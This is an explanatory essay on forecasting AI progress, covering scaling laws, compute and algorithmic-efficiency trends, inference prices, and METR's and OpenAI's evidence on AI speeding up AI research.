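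Tasks on which every existing model performs at chance are harder to forecast, because the scores have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on the task itself. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance earlier in pre-training than models that saw only a few examples, and more fine-tuning data made this happen even earlier. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to almost none to predict when an ordinary model should acquire the ability.

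They fitted the method to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was well within 0.1 nats of the true one. That tolerance is generous, since a fall of 0.1 nats takes about ten times the compute between the 10- and 32-billion-parameter models in the table above. By holding back the more fully trained versions, they also measured how early the method works:

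| Test | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the models used in the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Companies are increasing training compute several-fold a year, so this gives about a year's warning at best. By comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming results from models with a thousandth of its compute, but these were on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

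### Newer forecasts and reinforcement learning

Recent studies report smaller errors, though on easier forecasting problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. These figures are not comparable with Owen's 18 points, because the network is given the same model's earlier accuracy. Some tasks in the study reached a plateau or got worse with scale, which a logistic curve that only rises can't predict.

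*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy from the training budget without first predicting the loss, and reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a regular curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the literature and finds the same pattern in controlled experiments, but describes predictions of test scores as generally noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss. Companies also change their data and may train on material that resembles the tests, so a curve fitted to one developer's experiments can fail for the industry as a whole.

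Most of this work concerns pre-training. Reasoning models also depend on reinforcement learning, which the formula for text-prediction loss does not cover. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to this stage in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the early part of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run could predict the run's later performance. But the ceiling of the curve differed between training methods, so a forecaster can't assume that one company's curve will apply to another company's models.

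Reinforcement learning may also produce new kinds of behaviour. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, models can learn to check their work and backtrack after a mistake without seeing human examples of either. Medium-sized models trained with specialized data and reinforcement learning often match much larger ones, so pre-training compute alone is a worse guide to the abilities of today's models than it was for GPT-3's generation.

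### Forecasting one ability from a smooth loss

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much the loss will fall if the next model uses ten times the compute and the same methods. The law doesn't predict when this will happen, because that depends on when someone will spend that much. It also doesn't convert the loss into a score on any particular task. For that, a forecaster needs a second curve linking loss to task scores, and most of the uncertainty comes from that curve.

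The second curve is much easier to draw if current models already succeed occasionally. Snell and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04%, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. All three rates look like zero on an ordinary graph, but the largest model's was four times that of the smaller two. Such low rates are noisy, so testers need thousands of problems or many attempts at each one to follow the trend. From their fine-tuning experiments, Snell and colleagues predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to perform reliably above chance on these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained such a model, so the prediction is untested.

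The required success rate matters as much as the task. If a job has 20 independent steps, a model needs 96.6% accuracy on each step to finish it half the time, but 99.95% to finish it 99% of the time. Going from the first level to the second means cutting the error rate per step by a factor of almost 70. An ability can therefore seem to arrive suddenly in demonstrations and still take a long time to become dependable.

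A broad index such as the ECI can also rise steadily while scores on single tasks jump, because it averages over many benchmarks, much as the loss averages over many tokens. A forecaster can reasonably extend the index and still be very unsure when a particular ability will appear. A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that there will be time to prepare for a dangerous ability. Repeatedly testing models on the separate steps of a task would give earlier warning than waiting for a model to complete the whole task.

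## Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Scaling laws don't predict how quickly AI will progress over time, because that depends on how fast companies buy compute and how fast researchers find methods that need less of it. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, ability should therefore rise by the same amount every year, which would explain steady progress.

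### Training compute since 2010

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and few other measures in AI have grown so steadily for so long. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2012, and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many as AlexNet. That increase took under 13 years, an average growth factor of 5.1 a year. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6.

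Training compute grew much more slowly before deep learning. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it had doubled about every 20 months before 2010, or grown by a factor of 1.5 a year. The price of computing fell at about the same rate, by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a press account of an Epoch AI report on prices. Early researchers' budgets therefore seem to have stayed fairly constant, whereas budgets have since grown enormously.

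Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for roughly 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer runs for 33%. The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor.

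Chip performance per dollar has risen more slowly than chip performance. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown 5-fold. Compute per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale more than three-quarters of the growth in compute came from spending.

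Hardware progress has also been uneven. Performance per dollar improved by an average factor of 1.49 a year, but it barely changed from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

It is harder to say whether training compute is still on trend. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known, although fivefold annual growth would have raised the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Companies publish so little about their newest models that outsiders can't easily tell whether growth has slowed or larger runs have gone undisclosed.

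### Additions to computing capacity

Sales of AI chips are a more visible measure. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times a year in 2023. At the 2.5 rate, it doubles every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

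Leading AI supercomputers grew at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The record for a single data centre has since risen faster, doubling every seven months from August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the world's supply of AI compute grows 2.5-fold, because the largest run's share of that supply would double every year. If the largest run uses 1% of the supply today, its counterpart six years from now would need 64%. Long before then, either chip production would have to speed up or training runs would have to grow more slowly.

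### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to divide the least compute needed to reach a given score in one year by the least needed to reach it in a later year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or 1.7 times less each year.

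Few models have the same score, so researchers often estimate efficiency indirectly. They calculate how much improvement the extra compute should have brought and credit the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore also includes gains from better training data and any error in the assumed effect of compute.

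Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute went with 0.168 more units of ability. Among frontier models, ability at a fixed level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

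Small changes in the divisor change the estimate a lot because the divisor is in an exponent. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of a factor of 4 per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 to 50.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
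| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Frontier language models on the ability scale | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Catching up with an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The 2.8 figure comes from an earlier paper on language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes it as a halving of the required compute every eight months. The figure covers only improvements in how well models predict text. The ability scale also reflects gains from later training stages, which can improve test scores a lot without improving text prediction.

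The catch-up estimates track the least training compute used to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of 57. Later developers have an easier job than the first, since they can train small models on the output of stronger ones and already know that the result is possible. Some may also have trained on material that resembles the tests. And if the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next one looks like a bigger advance than it is.

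The results for single score levels ranged from 2 times to about 30,000 times per year, so neither average is precise. Excluding two very large models lowers the weighted average to 44 but doesn't change the median of 16. These numbers help forecast how soon smaller developers will match today's best models, but they don't measure how much improvements in methods are advancing the frontier.

### Gains that grow with scale

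All of these estimates assume a single efficiency multiplier for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time.

Most of the newer components tested saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times, so some of the improvements evidently overlap.

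The Transformer's advantage, however, grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

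The first two factors, the second of which is the change Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade could be as low as 20 times, less than the 32 times attributed to better hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency advantage of one modern type of Transformer over the LSTM grows by 63% a year because training budgets keep growing. The same model's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold as budgets grow. A single invention followed by years of rising budgets can therefore look like a steady stream of inventions. They conclude that algorithmic progress comes in rare large steps separated by long periods of small refinements.

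Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two large changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. But the experiments didn't cover training data or anything after 2023, including reasoning models. They are good evidence that efficiency depends on scale, but weaker evidence that two changes explain nearly all of the gain.

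*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the dependence on scale and illustrates it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 lifts capability to 10,000. If AI worked this way, better algorithms wouldn't help until training compute grew too. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests another reading of the evidence, which is that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

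### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the two inputs into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The table shows how much this growth depends on the disputed factor.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | Share of growth from efficiency |
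|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 times | 125 times | 0% |
| 2.1 | 10.5 times | 1,160 times | 32% |
| 3 | 15 times | 3,400 times | 41% |
| 6 | 30 times | 27,000 times | 53% |
| 50 | 250 times | 16 million times | 71% |

Even the two middle estimates, 3 and 6, differ by a factor of eight when compounded over three years. The catch-up figures don't belong in this calculation, because they measure the compute needed to repeat an old result.

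Training compute grew steadily through 2024, so it can't explain why progress sped up that year. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.35 units a year before that spring and 0.69 afterwards. Using their average Llama value, a fivefold yearly rise in compute contributes about 0.27 units in either period. That leaves 0.08 units before the change and 0.42 after it, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.6 and 12 times a year. The exact figures are uncertain because the Llama estimate is, but the acceleration must have come from something other than training compute, such as better training methods or more computation when models answer questions.

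Compute and efficiency together fit the observed rise in ability well over the whole period, but this also proves little, because researchers define efficiency as whatever part of the rise compute doesn't explain.

### The price of a fixed result

Prices provide a separate measure of efficiency, which includes the cost of running a model. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It uses the cheapest model that reaches each score and counts all the tokens the model needs, because a model with a low price per token can be expensive if its answers are very long.

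Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could reach a set score on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents, a drop of about 725-fold. That is roughly 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

The cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. Pplware reports that it drops by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. The yearly decline slows from a factor of about 75 to less than 5. Epoch AI suggests, without having tested it, that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. Prices can therefore fall fast even when algorithms improve slowly. The series is also short, and Tom's Hardware's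 *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures before 2023 are extrapolations.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes this to market forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. An older analysis by Epoch AI, based on prices per token, found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

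A separate dispute is whether AI work is getting cheaper overall. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models write longer outputs, which someone has to pay for every time. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. Both can be right, since last year's tasks may cost a tenth as much while customers spend more than ever on this year's. METR (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only for models that can reach it, so this measure can't show what the next capability will cost.

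### What could slow the inputs

Money may run short first. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is quadrupling every year. At that pace, it would rise from $40 billion a year to about $2.6 trillion in three years, which is more than any company's yearly revenue. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find other investors.

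Power is the other large constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading systems' power needs doubled every year. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, and four more doublings would bring them to about 16 gigawatts. Building a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, so staying on trend means planning a site with four times the power of today's largest. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030.

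Longer training runs can't add much more to the growth in training compute. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, partly because a model that trains for too long would miss improvements made during the run. Without longer runs, the other two trends since 2018 would increase training compute only about 2.4-fold a year.

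Memory chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once. This also matters for reinforcement learning, where models must generate their own attempts. Jason Li of Epoch AI used expected memory shipments to estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once (Stewart, 2026, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

Data needs grow more slowly than compute. If developers split extra compute evenly between larger models and more text, a fivefold increase in compute requires 2.2 times as many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 40 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text. If compute grows fivefold each year, a single run would need all of that text in about two and a half years. Developers can reuse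 text, generate more with AI or spend a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning, so growth in compute need not stop then. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that larger datasets may force developers to accept lower-quality text.

A slowdown in compute growth could also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If compute growth fell from 5 to 2.5 times a year while efficiency kept improving 3 times a year, effective compute would still grow 7.5 times a year. But if efficiency gains depend on scale and slowed in proportion, they would fall to 1.9 times a year and effective compute would grow only 4.7 times, unless new methods, perhaps found with the help of AI, made up the difference.

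## Records from inside AI companies

AI systems now help improve AI, so the pace of progress may depend on how good those systems already are. This effect can appear late in release records, because companies use their best models for research before anyone outside can test them. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing measurements of how much its researchers rely on AI, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

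### The feedback argument

If a new model makes a company's researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up work on the one after it even more. A forecast that extends the past rate of progress will then be too low.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, calls this recursive self-improvement and defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and builds its successor without human help. The process has begun under the first definition, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached the second.

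The loop doesn't have to keep getting faster. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further advance takes more work. Suppose each generation of models speeds up research by a factor f, and the next equal advance takes g times as much work:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × g ÷ f

If f is 1.5, g is 1.2 and the last generation took 12 months, the next three will take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If f is 1.2 and g is 1.5, they will take 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows even though AI makes researchers faster with each generation. Neither f nor g is well known, and both could change from one generation to the next.

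Parts of the work that AI can't speed up also limit the gain. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

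OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, accepts this point. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power may be another bottleneck. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms add nothing until training compute also grows.

But researchers can also change what they do. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

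One reader of Kwa's analysis argued that code output could at most double if researchers spent half their time on other work and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers now do more code-heavy research, or that much of the extra code is padding or waste. Research has sped up much only in the first case.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

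METR's staff had thought that a marked acceleration at Anthropic was unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on growth in compute. They worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The data covered three recent unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try these models itself. METR had the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to each model, so the choice of release date could not distort the timing.

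METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also gave a broader judgement that draws on non-public evidence. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

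### How firm is the doubling?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The AECI measures the later models mostly on harder tasks, so the ratio between the two rates depends on how the index spaces hard tasks relative to easy ones.

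The estimate is less sensitive to other choices. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave an estimate near two. The result doesn't seem to depend on any single model or test, but these checks can't show that the scale has the right spacing.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that part of the rise was a one-off jump. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-time gain in ability. Allowing for that gain, he estimates the speed-up at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted.

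If Mythos was a single step and progress then returned to its old pace, later models should eventually lower the estimated speed-up. So far they have raised it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's report accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. This favours a change of slope, but the evidence covers only a few months of models.

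The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than its measured pace before October 2025, the speed-up shrinks from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic's acceleration does look smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez.

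All these estimates use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on messier work. But METR warns that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For instance, scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, everything else must have sped up by more than the overall figure. By Ho and colleagues' figures for the industry since early 2024, compute adds about 0.27 units of ability a year and better methods add 0.42. If compute keeps adding 0.27, better methods must add 1.11 to double the total, or 2.6 times as much as before. This is a rough guide, and Anthropic's own split between compute and methods may differ.

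METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR treats the number as a subjective estimate and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the speed-up. Rodriguez points out that the faster period began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they don't explain why it has lasted. In the interviews Brinsa describes, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said staff test far more ideas with AI's help, and that they used to skip some experiments because each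 idea took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which excluded faster growth in training compute but not in every other kind of spending, such as computing power for experiments, data and staff. To separate the effects of these inputs from AI's help, researchers would need the internal figures that Anthropic withheld.

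Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and Brinsa says METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The answers are at least compatible with a doubling, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

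METR had doubts about such surveys before it arrived at Anthropic. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and the company for counting one missing answer as a negative one. Answers also depend on what a survey asks people to estimate. In a survey by METR (2026) in the spring, participants said that AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

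METR found no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as more information came in.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and he accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Even the people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret. Some public evidence supports the AECI result, but readers have to take the 80% figure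 largely on trust.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly the speed METR measured. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company planned to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator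 implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

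Anthropic's published figures rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, followed by the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. These numbers and METR's 1.9 are not independent, because they describe the same company and METR's calculation uses Anthropic's own index. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

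The benchmark evidence alone could not have settled whether the company was above or below the threshold of 2. That value is well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a small change in the method can move the central estimate across the threshold.

Anthropic also estimates that by August, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure measures how work is divided, so it could rise quickly even if the models contributed little to the most important steps.

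### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI records how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

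| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Because success rates differ so much between tasks, the overall rate can change even when the agents haven't. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of all requests to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the measured increase. The overall rate can also understate improvement if people respond to better agents by giving them harder problems.

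In OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and only when it could establish the outcome. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once. These numbers describe what researchers and agents achieve together in daily work, and are less tightly controlled than a benchmark.

OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than its models' measured capability. In October its agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. By OpenAI's own version of the ECI, its frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods and models. Much of the extra agent time may go to work that humans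 would not have bothered to do, and its effect may take months to appear in a finished model.

People still supply most of the important ideas. When OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training named the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited all of those ideas to people. Some pre-training specialists said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested key insights.

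In late November OpenAI also released its internal measurements of how well its models predict text before later training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement since GPT-5.3. Broad benchmark scores rose throughout that time, so most of the gains up to late 2025 probably came from later training and reasoning. Ord suspects that the pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the pattern is real, the source of the gains changed while broad benchmark scores rose steadily.

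### Naam's case against the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that records of real work contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The time horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times his estimates.

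Naam acknowledges that part of this gap comes from METR's task times, since specialists who know the code can work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks and aren't limited to work a computer can score. His figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do several hours of a researcher's work.

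If the doubling time is four months, a constant 33-fold gap would push forecast dates back by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

That claim depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's rates for the two task lengths, with three hours and six hours as rough midpoints, gives these horizons:

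| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as recent benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The two rows differ because the fitted curve was flatter in October than in March, meaning that success fell less steeply as tasks got longer. If the steepness had stayed the same, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months. Two task lengths are too few to measure steepness well, and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks used in the fit.

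OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim about how reliable agents are more firmly than the claim about how their reliability grows. This distinction matters for the feedback argument because an agent that succeeds half the time can speed up research if a person can check its work quickly, but one working without supervision needs a much higher success rate.

### From one company to the whole field

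Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace, the frontier may not have. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year, and a company 5 points behind them speeds up from 10 points a year to 19. The company will take a year to catch up, and until then its acceleration won't change the frontier's pace. The frontier will rise faster only after the company takes the lead, and only if it can keep up its pace without rivals' published results to learn from.

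The public record shows no comparable doubling among released models over the same year. This doesn't refute METR, because its strongest evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. If Anthropic later releases models of similar strength, the public index should then rise above its old trend. If it holds them back, outsiders will see slower progress than the company does.

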